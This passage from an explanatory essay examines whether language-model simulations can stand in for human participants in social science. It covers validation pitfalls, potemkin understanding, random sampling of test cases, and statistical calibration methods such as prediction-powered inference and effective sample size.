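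Their argument rests partly on the training text, which contains much more from some groups than from others. In a later essay, *Making Automation Work for Social Scientists*, Crockett (2026) writes that models entrench dominant viewpoints while obscuring that they do so. The argument also rests on the human data available for validation, which come disproportionately from Western, educated and fairly rich populations. These populations probably also produced much of the training text. Researchers would then check a simulator most thoroughly on the groups it simulates best, and miss its errors on other groups.

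Unrepresentative training text doesn't prove that a simulator will fail for a particular group. A small share of an enormous body of text may still be enough for a model to learn what the group thinks. Researchers could help settle the matter by finalising the simulator's set-up and then collecting human data from several under-studied groups. If the errors were no larger for those groups than for well-studied ones, that would be a good answer to Crockett and Messeri. Pollsters have found larger errors for some minorities, which suggests that current simulators would fail this test.

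A reply, *AI Tools Can Enhance, Not Threaten, Generalizability*, calls their critique "correct but incomplete". It argues that studies of remote or marginalised communities are rare because they are expensive and difficult, and that models can make them easier if researchers pair the models with human validation. This is a reasonable defence of models as research tools, but it accepts the objection to replacing participants with them, so it doesn't defend heuristic validation.

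D'Alessandro and Thompson add that cheap simulations may draw researchers towards questions that suit simulation, even if the answers are accurate. This could also make the record of successful matches misleading, because a growing share of comparisons would involve questions that models handle well.

### Why the same answers can come from different processes

Suppose that shoppers buy any product that costs less than $5, and that a simulator predicts they will buy any well-known brand. If all the well-known brands in the test cost less than $5 and everything else costs more, the simulator will be right every time. It will be wrong about a well-known brand that costs $7. The test could not have revealed this problem, because the two rules give the same answer for every product in it.

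Centaur, the model trained on psychology experiments, had a similar problem. It could still predict people's choices in some experiments after researchers had removed the instructions. D'Alessandro and Thompson describe how a researcher might try out new instructions on Centaur, see no change in its predictions and conclude that the instructions would make no difference to people, when in fact the predictions did not depend on the instructions. *Snake Oil or Panacea?* (2026) reports that models predicting behaviour in several studies relied on accidental patterns, and that under new conditions their predictions sometimes reversed the true relationship.

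#### Potemkin understanding

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, explain why a short test can work for people and fail for models. Human misunderstandings of a concept are few and regular, so an examiner can choose a small set of questions that only someone who understands the concept will answer correctly. For example, someone who wrongly thinks that the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one or two questions will reveal the mistake.

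Questions that test people's understanding of a concept will also work for models if models misunderstand it in the same ways as people. Otherwise, a model can answer every question correctly and still not understand the concept. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding. For example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that didn't fit it, and then recognised that they didn't rhyme.

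Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. When a model had defined a concept correctly, it failed 40 per cent of the time to produce or edit an example of it. It also misclassified about 28 per cent of examples, where guessing would get 50 per cent wrong. The researchers argue that people who understood the concepts would not make such mistakes, but they support this with selected examples instead of giving people the same tasks. Some of the tasks, such as spotting a psychological bias in a Reddit post, may be difficult for people too.

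A test of newer models gives more mixed evidence. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on puzzles that require working out the rule that changes one coloured grid into another. The models solved between 63 and 89 per cent of the puzzles in the usual format, but they passed all five additional tests of the rule, such as writing it as a program and repairing a faulty example, on only 21 to 58 per cent. Much of this drop is to be expected, because passing five tests is harder than passing one. A model that passed each test 85 per cent of the time would pass all five only 44 per cent of the time if the results were independent.

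Beger and colleagues compared varied and repeated tests on 20 puzzles where GPT-5.4 had already passed everything, keeping the number of tests the same. Five different tests exposed a failure in 25.5 per cent of trials, compared with 20.2 per cent for one kind of test repeated five times. When one of the five kinds was left out, the figures were 15.0 and 14.4 per cent, so the advantage of varied tests is uncertain.

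There is better evidence that the choice of test affects which model looks best. Kimi K2.5 solved fewer puzzles than MiniMax M2.5 in the usual format (63 per cent compared with 73) but passed all five other tests more often (39 per cent compared with 21).

The point about short tests also applies to simulations, although none of these models was simulating people and a simulator can reproduce a bias without understanding it. If a person shows the default effect in one experiment, a psychologist has some reason to expect it in a similar one. But digital twins showed a strong default effect in a classic experiment and did not show it in a new one.

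### Why intuition is a poor guide

People tend to judge what a model can do from what they know about other people. We would not think to check whether someone who can do advanced mathematics can tell that 3.9 is larger than 3.11, but some language models have got such comparisons wrong.

*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024) uses the term "human generalisation function" for how people, after seeing a model's answer to one question, form beliefs about whether it will answer another correctly. The paper shows that a model can be better than its predecessor on every question and still cause more errors in use, because people rely on it for questions it answers incorrectly.

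In a made-up example, an old simulator gets 90 out of 100 familiar questions right and 20 out of 100 unfamiliar ones. Its mistakes are so odd that a researcher uses it only for familiar questions, so 10 per cent of the answers used are wrong. A new simulator gets 95 and 50 right, and its answers are convincing enough that the researcher uses it for both kinds. Now 55 of the 200 answers used are wrong, or 27.5 per cent. The new simulator is better on both kinds of question, but the researcher ends up with a larger share of wrong answers.

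This is a problem for heuristic validation because researchers usually use their own judgment to decide whether B is similar enough to A. An economist may see two versions of a trust game as nearly identical because people play them in much the same way, but the model may respond to differences in wording that players would hardly notice.

### Does a simulator have to work like a human mind?

If a simulator's answers were reliable enough, it might not matter how it produced them. Flórez Sánchez (2025), in *LLM-based Simulations of Human Behavior in Psychological Research*, distinguishes between a trustful position, held by people willing to judge a simulator by its results, and a distrustful one, held by people who also want to know how it works, because a faulty process can produce correct results.

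This disagreement reflects different views of what makes one thing a scientific model of another. On one view, a model represents its target because the two share relevant properties, as a scale model of a bridge shares the proportions of the real one, so a simulator would have to resemble the human mind in some way. On another view, a model represents its target if scientists can use it to draw sound conclusions about the target, so a simulator could represent people without working like them.

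Philosophers who hold a view called reliabilism accept an opaque computer simulation if its past performance shows that it is very likely to work properly. This is the most natural defence of heuristic validation, but it still needs the premise that a match with past results generalises to new uses. A process is reliable for a particular range of uses, and a good record on some survey experiments shows that a simulator is reliable for similar ones. Flórez Sánchez says that it would be careless to assume, without further scrutiny, that success in one area of psychology carries over to others.

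The distrustful position has its own difficulty, because scientists don't understand the human mind well enough to say exactly what a simulator would have to share with it. Flórez Sánchez thinks it would be too rigid to reject every use of simulations until they can. Partial knowledge can help. A researcher who knows that Centaur sometimes fails to follow its instructions has a good reason not to use it to test instructions, even without knowing much else about how it works.

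*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* argues that creating human-like AI by training it on data is computationally intractable, and that any model produced in the near future will therefore be a "decoy" that fails under rigorous testing. Even if this is right, a decoy could still predict the answers to a particular survey. The argument counts against claims that a model is a mind like ours and against the broadest claims for simulation, but a pollster can't use it to decide whether to trust the next estimate.

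### The comparison with convenience samples

Defenders of simulation can also point out that researchers already generalise from people who are easy to recruit, such as psychology students. They can argue that if it is acceptable to draw conclusions about pensioners from a sample of students, it should also be acceptable to draw them from a language model.

The comparison with student samples is fair up to a point. A study of students supports a conclusion about pensioners only if the two groups are alike in the ways that matter, and heuristic validation needs the same premise. Anyone who accepts that premise without argument for students cannot consistently reject simulators just for needing it. A model may have an advantage, because its training text includes writing by and about pensioners, while the student sample contains no pensioners.

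But students and pensioners are both human, with the same kind of memory and attention. They get tired and embarrassed, and they live with the consequences of what they do. Gao, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Take caution in using LLMs as human surrogates*, stress that language models lack the bodily experience that shapes human thinking. Because people have so much in common, a psychologist can often name the differences that might matter, such as age, income or health, and check whether the effect depends on them. A simulator's errors may depend on things that would hardly affect a person, such as whether the prompt mentions someone's age before their income.

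Sample size also means something different for simulated respondents. If one of 200 students misreads a question, most of the others probably won't, but 200 simulated respondents usually come from one model, so the same mistake may appear in every response.

Researchers also have much more experience with the ways people mislead them. D'Alessandro and Thompson give the example of placebos, which control for the effect of expecting a treatment to work. Such human tendencies change slowly, so a precaution that worked twenty years ago probably still works. New models come out every few months, and a precaution developed for one may be unnecessary or inadequate for the next.

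These differences make students a better basis for generalising about people, though still not a good one. People in different cultures can respond very differently despite having the same kind of mind, and psychologists have often been too quick to treat results from Western students as facts about everyone. That habit is therefore a weak precedent for simulation. A careful psychologist who wants to apply an effect found in students to pensioners will test it on pensioners too.

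## What evidence would justify using simulated responses in place of people?

The evidence needed depends on what the researcher wants to claim. A researcher who only wants ideas for a study needs little evidence that the simulator is accurate, as long as people take part in the study itself. To claim that a simulator is accurate across a range of cases, a researcher needs human answers to a random sample of those cases. To estimate what people think or do, a researcher needs some human answers to the question being studied, and can use them to correct the simulated ones.

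### Simulating first and testing on people afterwards

In simulate-then-validate, researchers use simulations only to choose which studies to run on people, and they draw their findings from the human data. A poor simulation can waste money or cause researchers to miss a good idea, but it doesn't bias the final result.

Hullman and colleagues give the example of a researcher who suspects that mindfulness exercises make students more willing to study. The researcher could test many exercises and measure willingness to study in many ways, and probably only a few combinations would show an effect. Running a small pilot for each combination is expensive, and small pilots produce many false positives. A simulator can cheaply generate thousands of responses to every combination.

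Some exploratory uses hardly depend on accuracy. A researcher can use simulated respondents to check whether a questionnaire sends people to the wrong page, or to generate awkward data and test whether a planned analysis can handle it. Researchers could also simulate old experiments to help decide which ones to repeat with people first.

Choosing between designs depends more on accuracy, particularly when the true effects are small. Suppose a researcher has 100 designs, of which 10 work and 90 have no effect, and can test only 20 on people. A random 20 would include two that work, on average. The researcher instead tests the 20 with the largest simulated effects. The simulator's errors vary across designs, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 4 points.

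| True effect of the designs that work | Working designs among the 20 tested |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 2.7 |
| 4 points | 5.1 |
| 8 points | 8.1 |

When effects are 8 points, the researcher finds most of the working designs with a fifth of the tests, but when effects are 1 point, the simulation is barely better than choosing at random.

Many effects in social science are small, with correlations of about 0.1 to 0.35. The smallest are the most expensive to test, because a study needs about 780 people for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.1, but only about 60 for one of 0.35. Simulation is therefore least helpful for choosing designs when effects are smallest and each human test costs the most.

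#### An automated example

In *Automated Social Science*, Manning, Zhu and Horton (2024) built a system that proposes hypotheses, designs experiments, runs them on simulated people and analyses the results. They used it to study a bail hearing, a job interview, an art auction and bargaining over a mug. For the mug, the system ran 405 conversations, varying the buyer's budget, the seller's lowest acceptable price and the seller's attachment to the mug. The four experiments took about five hours and cost just over $1,000.

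The researchers then asked GPT-4 to predict the results without running the simulations. It got the direction right for 10 of the 12 effects. The two effects it got wrong, the seller's attachment and the interviewer's friendliness, were small. Its estimates were 13.2 times too large on average, or 5.3 times excluding the most extreme one.

Hullman and colleagues cite this result to support the view that models are worse at predicting the direction of small effects. That view is probably right, but this result is weak evidence for it. No people took part in these experiments, so the comparison shows only how well GPT-4 predicted simulations that also ran on GPT-4. The effect of friendliness was so close to zero that its direction in the simulation was uncertain. When the researchers averaged 100 predictions made at a higher temperature, only 8 of the 12 directions were right, and one of the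 new mistakes was about the seller's lowest price, which had one of the stronger effects.

The auction gives a better reason to run simulations instead of just asking the model what would happen. In theory, the final price should be close to the second-highest bidder's budget. The simulated prices typically differed from the theoretical price by about $11, while GPT-4's direct predictions of the simulated prices were off by about $93. The simulation produced information that the researchers could not get by asking GPT-4. They would still have to run the auction with people to find out whether the simulated prices were right.

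Hullman and colleagues suggest that laboratories report both how they used simulations to choose designs and the final results from human participants. Over time, these reports would show how much to trust a simulator's ranking of designs. Researchers would also need to test a few designs that the simulator ranked low, to learn which good ones it had missed.

### Measuring accuracy over a defined list of cases

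A researcher who wants to make a claim about the simulator itself can define exactly which cases the claim covers. The procedure has four steps:

1. List every scenario in the target setting, such as all combinations of a product's price, size and slogan.
2. Draw scenarios from the list at random and collect human answers to them.
3. Use some of these scenarios to choose the prompt.
4. Measure the simulator's error on the rest.

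The average error in the last step is a fair estimate of the average error over the whole list, and the researcher can calculate an ordinary confidence interval for it.

The error on a random sample of scenarios can be used to estimate the average error on the full list even if the model has memorised some of them, because the sample contains about the same share of memorised scenarios as the list. Suppose the model has memorised 20 per cent, with an error of 2 points on those and 10 points on the others. The average error is then about 8.4 points in both the list and the sample. For a new scenario, which the model can't have memorised, the researcher should expect an error nearer 10 points, or larger if the scenario is of a different kind.

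#### A test on 1,500 games

In *General Social Agents*, Manning and Horton (2025) applied this idea to strategic games. They began with an existing game in which two players each request between 11 and 20 shekels. Each player receives the amount they request, plus a bonus if it is exactly one shekel less than the other player's request. A good choice therefore depends on how many steps ahead the other player is thinking. The researchers wrote prompts describing different levels of strategic reasoning and found the mixture of prompts that best matched a sample of fewer than 200 human choices.

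They then tested this mixture on two variants of the game that also had human data. For comparison, they tested a set of prompts that told each simulated player to pick a particular number. That set matched the original choices perfectly but failed on the variants. Splitting the original data in two would not have exposed the problem, because the same numbers would have fitted both halves.

Next, Manning and Horton varied the range of numbers, the size of the bonus and the rules for winning it, which produced 883,320 games. They sampled 1,500 at random and recruited 4,500 people, each of whom played one game. The final data covered 4,249 people and 1,490 games. Because they had chosen their prompts months earlier using the original game, they could use all the sampled games to measure accuracy.

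About three people played each game, which is far too few to estimate how people play any one game but enough to estimate an average over the list. The researchers can learn more about that average by adding games than by adding players to the same games.

The table shows how much more probability the strategic prompts gave to people's actual choices than other methods did, averaged on a logarithmic scale.

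| Compared with | Ratio |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o without the strategic prompts | 1.54 |
| Cognitive hierarchy model, an established formula for how people reason about opponents | 1.48 |
| Nash equilibrium, in which neither player could do better by changing their choice | 1.38 |
| Treating every option as equally likely | 1.22 |

The last row is the hardest baseline to beat, although it uses only the number of options in the game. The ratios imply that GPT-4o without the strategic prompts gave people's choices about a fifth less probability than treating every option as equally likely did. A ratio of 1.22 is a modest improvement, which in a game with ten options would raise the probability of the actual choice from 10 per cent to about 12. The strategic simulation's most likely option was the one that 24 per cent of people picked, while random guessing would have been right about 9 per cent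 of the time.

Manning and Horton registered most of this analysis before collecting the human data, but added the comparison with the cognitive hierarchy model later. Both have a financial interest in Expected Parrot, a company that makes software for such simulations, and Horton advises Anthropic.

Because the games were a random sample, these average results hold for the whole list, within their margins of error. The results apply to people like the online workers who took part. Manning and Horton say no statistical guarantee extends to other settings, though they expect similar methods to work in some. A researcher who wants to simulate an auction would need to define a list of auctions and sample from it.

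A researcher also can't tell from an average over the list whether the simulator is right about a particular game. The strategic prompts did better than GPT-4o alone in about 72 per cent of the games, but the researchers could not have known in advance which ones. A company can list every combination of price and pack size, but many target settings are hard to list, such as the questions that next year's news will raise for pollsters.

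### Correcting an estimate with human answers

Statistical calibration uses a sample of human answers to remove a simulator's error from an estimate, including the bias that arises when errors differ between groups or conditions. The researcher measures the error by simulating the same people who answered the question and comparing the simulated answers with their real ones.

A common version is prediction-powered inference. For a population mean, the estimate is

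*H* + *λ* × (*S*<sub>large</sub> − *S*<sub>same</sub>),

where

- *H* is the average answer of the *n* people who took part;
- *S*<sub>same</sub> is the average simulated answer for those same *n* people;
- *S*<sub>large</sub> is the average simulated answer for *N* other people from the same population, whose background traits are known;
- *λ* (lambda) is a weight, usually between 0 and 1, that sets how much the simulation counts.

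Suppose 100 people answer a question on a 100-point scale and their average is 52. The simulated average is 60 for the same people and 61 for 10,000 others. With a weight of 1, the estimate is 52 + (61 − 60) = 53, whereas simulation alone would have given 61.

The simulator is 8 points too high for the 100 people who took part. If it is also about 8 points too high for everyone else, the error cancels out when one simulated average is subtracted from the other. The remaining 1-point difference suggests that people in the wider population would answer slightly higher than these 100. A simulator that gave averages of 80 and 81 would lead to the same estimate of 53.

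#### Choosing the weight

A weight of 1 can make the estimate less precise than one based on the human answers alone. Suppose human and simulated answers each have a standard deviation of 25 and correlate at 0.35 across people.

| Method | Estimate | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation alone | 61 | 0.5 |
| People alone (weight 0) | 52 | 4.9 |
| Corrected with a weight of 1 | 53 | 5.6 |
| Corrected with a weight of 0.35 | 52.4 | 4.6 |

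The simulation alone has by far the smallest margin of error, but that margin does not include the simulator's constant error of about 8 points. If the simulated answers get a weight of 1, the estimate includes all the random differences between them and the human answers, and at a correlation of 0.35 these add more noise than the simulation removes. Researchers therefore use the data to choose the weight that gives the smallest margin. If the simulated answers contain no useful information, that weight is close to zero and the estimate is almost the same as the human average.

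The method doesn't require an accurate simulator, but the two groups must come from the same population, or the researcher must know how to reweight them. The researcher must not have trained the simulator on the human answers used for the correction, since it would then look more accurate for those people than for everyone else. The samples must also be large enough for the usual formulas to apply.

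#### Other ways to make the correction

Design-based supervised learning starts from the simulated average and subtracts the simulation's average error among the people who took part. In the example, that is 61 − (60 − 52) = 53, the same as prediction-powered inference with a weight of 1. The researcher can also interview a larger share of some groups than others. If half of rural residents and a tenth of urban residents take part, each rural person's error counts for two people and each urban person's for ten. The main assumption is that the researcher knows everyone's chance of taking part and that nobody's chance is zero. This is often untrue of online panels, where people choose whether to join. For such cases, Hullman and colleagues describe a method by Guerdan and colleagues that is valid if either the model of who takes part or the model of how they answer is correct.

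In learned bias correction, the researcher uses the human data to predict the simulator's error from people's traits, then subtracts the predicted error from each simulated response. This can remove a false gap between groups. The researcher has to model the error well, which is difficult with 100 people and 30 traits because the model may fit chance patterns in the sample. A simpler version fits a line that predicts human answers from simulated ones. If the line is 22 + 0.5 × the simulated answer, a simulated average of 61 becomes 52.5. This assumes that the same line applies to people whose answers were only simulated.

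#### Treatment effects

Researchers can correct the estimated effect of an experiment in a similar way. *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package* (Van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) describes software that offers several methods for doing this. Some of them use two simulated answers for each person, one under treatment and one under control. The two answers usually rise and fall together, so their difference varies less than it would if the answers came from separate groups. The weight can also differ between conditions, which helps if the simulator predicts people better in one than in the other.

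*Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* derives estimators that are unbiased even in small samples, provided that the people who take part are a random sample of the group being studied and the researcher assigns them to conditions at random. An unbiased estimator is right on average over many repetitions of the study, but any one estimate can still be wrong by chance. With only 20 people, the estimate of a simulator's error would be very rough.

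### How much human data does the correction save?

The saving depends on how closely the simulated answers follow the differences between people. Write *h* for a person's answer and *s* for the simulated one. The variance of the corrected mean, which determines its margin of error, is

*λ*² Var(*s*) / *N* + Var(*h* − *λs*) / *n*.

With a very large simulated sample, the first term is close to zero. The best weight is then Cov(*h*, *s*) / Var(*s*), which reduces the second term to (1 − *r*²) Var(*h*) / *n*, where *r* is the correlation between human and simulated answers. The human answers alone would give Var(*h*) / *n*. The corrected estimate is therefore as precise as one from

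*n* / (1 − *r*²)

people. Statisticians call this the effective sample size.

| Correlation across people | 100 people are worth | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 104 | 4% |
| 0.35 | 114 | 14% |
| 0.50 | 133 | 33% |
| 0.71 | about 200 | about 100% |
| 0.90 | 526 | 426% |

The correlation here is between individual people's answers to one question and the simulated answers for the same people. The correlation of 0.85 was between the simulated and human effects of different experiments, so it is little evidence of how well a simulator tells one person from another. The digital twins that Peng and colleagues tested had a correlation of only 0.20 with their human counterparts in new studies, so a typical outcome would have gained about 4 per cent.

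Adding simulated responses to human ones has improved precision only modestly. Broska, Howes and van Loon (2025), in *The Mixed Subjects Design*, combined human and simulated decisions in moral dilemmas. Hullman and colleagues report that adding 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human ones raised the effective sample size to at most 11,275, a gain of about 13 per cent. That gain would make a confidence interval about 6 per cent narrower and, by the formula for a mean, corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35 between human and simulated decisions.

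Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, used 100 human answers to correct simulations of three survey questions, on diet, living standards and the US Supreme Court. They compared four ways of building a simulator, using small language models. Without correction, the simulated averages were wrong by 35 to 86 per cent, depending on the method. Correction with a tuned weight reduced the error to between 3 and 5 per cent.

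Most of this improvement came from the human answers. The tuned weights averaged between 0.05 and 0.3, so the corrected estimates were mostly human averages with a small adjustment. A better measure of the simulation's contribution is the gain in effective sample size over the 100 human answers alone. The average gain was between 1 and 7 per cent, depending on the method, and the largest gain on any question was 14 per cent. With the weight fixed at 1, the effective sample size fell by 32 to 43 per cent on average.

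Correcting the overall average can also make a subgroup's estimate worse. On the diet question, the error for men fell from 13.9 to 8.7 per cent, but the error for women rose from 4.6 to 7.3 per cent. A researcher who wants an estimate for each group needs enough people from each group to correct its estimate separately.

#### Could better simulators save more?

A researcher can also use some of the human answers to fine-tune the simulator. With 1,000 answers to the diet question, Krsteski and colleagues got the smallest error by using 200 for fine-tuning and 800 for correction. Using more for fine-tuning tended to improve precision but increased the error, and the size of the benefit was uncertain.

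*Beyond the Mean* (2026) reports that Huang and colleagues reduced the amount of human data needed by 53 to 69 per cent by fine-tuning a model to reproduce how the distribution of answers shifts between groups. That would be far more useful than a gain of 14 per cent, but fine-tuning alone doesn't guarantee an unbiased estimate for a new question. A researcher could fine-tune the model on some people's answers and use other people's answers to correct its estimates.

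Correction can also gain only so much from any simulator, because people's own answers vary over time. If their answers on two occasions correlate at 0.5, even a simulator that predicted everyone's stable opinion perfectly would correlate with a single answer at only about 0.71 (√0.5), and would at most double the effective sample size. A simulator can do much better on questions where people's answers are stable, such as which party they support.

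### Why simulate if people have already answered?

Anyone with enough human answers to correct a simulator could use those answers instead. Hullman and colleagues raise this objection themselves, and it is usually right for small studies.

To illustrate how to plan a study, van Loon and Kanopka assume that a human response costs $5 and a simulated one costs 1 cent. Suppose a researcher has 100 human answers and adds 1,000 simulated people, and the correlation between human and simulated answers is 0.35. The gain is equivalent to adding about 12 people, who would cost $60, while the simulated responses cost $11. A saving of about $50 would hardly justify the time it takes to set up the simulation and explain it to readers.

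The same percentage is worth more in a large study. The 1,275 extra people in the study by Broska and colleagues would cost $6,375 at these prices, while the simulated responses would cost about $1,100. Calibration is also more attractive when each participant is expensive, as in a survey of surgeons, or when the budget allows only a few people in each of many conditions. Hullman and colleagues also suggest using it for health interventions, because precision can matter a great deal and budgets are limited.

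Even then, most of the money should go on people. In an example with invented data, Van Loon and Kanopka's software recommends spending a $5,000 budget on 970 people and 7,500 simulated participants, instead of on 1,000 people. This mixed design would be about as precise as one with 1,900 people. But simulated and human answers in the example correlate at between 0.6 and 0.8, much higher than in the studies above. A researcher can estimate the actual correlation with a small pilot and abandon the simulation if it is too low.

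As the objection shows, calibration often saves little, but that is a reason to rely on the human answers rather than on heuristic validation. When there are no human answers to a question, as with voters in 1936, a researcher can't calibrate the simulation and has no other way to measure its error on that question.

### What should a validation report state?

Before relying on a simulator's accuracy figure, a reader needs to know what it covers. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Arti-“fickle” Intelligence*, propose guidelines for deciding when a model has succeeded or failed at a task. The table below lists the information that matters most for simulated responses, using the made-up example of a city council that wants to know what residents think of a new charge for driving into the centre.

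| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Target setting | Adults living in the city, asked in March about the proposed charge |
| Quantity estimated | The gap in support between drivers and non-drivers, in percentage points |
| How the researchers chose the test cases | 400 adults drawn at random from the same list as the simulated residents |
| Leakage check | The model's release date, the date when the council first published the proposal, and a search for earlier polls about it |
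| Baselines | The error from using the 400 human answers alone, and from assuming that the gap is the same as in a neighbouring city |
| Subgroup errors | The error and its margin for drivers and non-drivers, and for each age group |
| Set-ups tried | All 12 combinations of model and prompt, with the result of each |

The quantity needs to be specified exactly because a simulator that is accurate on overall support may still be inaccurate on the gap. The baselines should include the best estimate available without a simulator, which for the council might mean copying its neighbour's results. The last row lets readers check whether the results are sensitive to set-up, as Cummins found.

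Before they see the results, the researchers should also decide how large an error is acceptable. For the council, this depends on its decision. If it will go ahead only when the gap is below 20 points, a 5-point error is harmless when the estimate is 8 but could change the decision when the estimate is 18.

A company that sells simulated responses can complete much of this table once and reuse it, but the target setting and the quantity change with every customer. Its published accuracy applies to a new customer's question only if that question comes from the same population of questions as the company's test cases.
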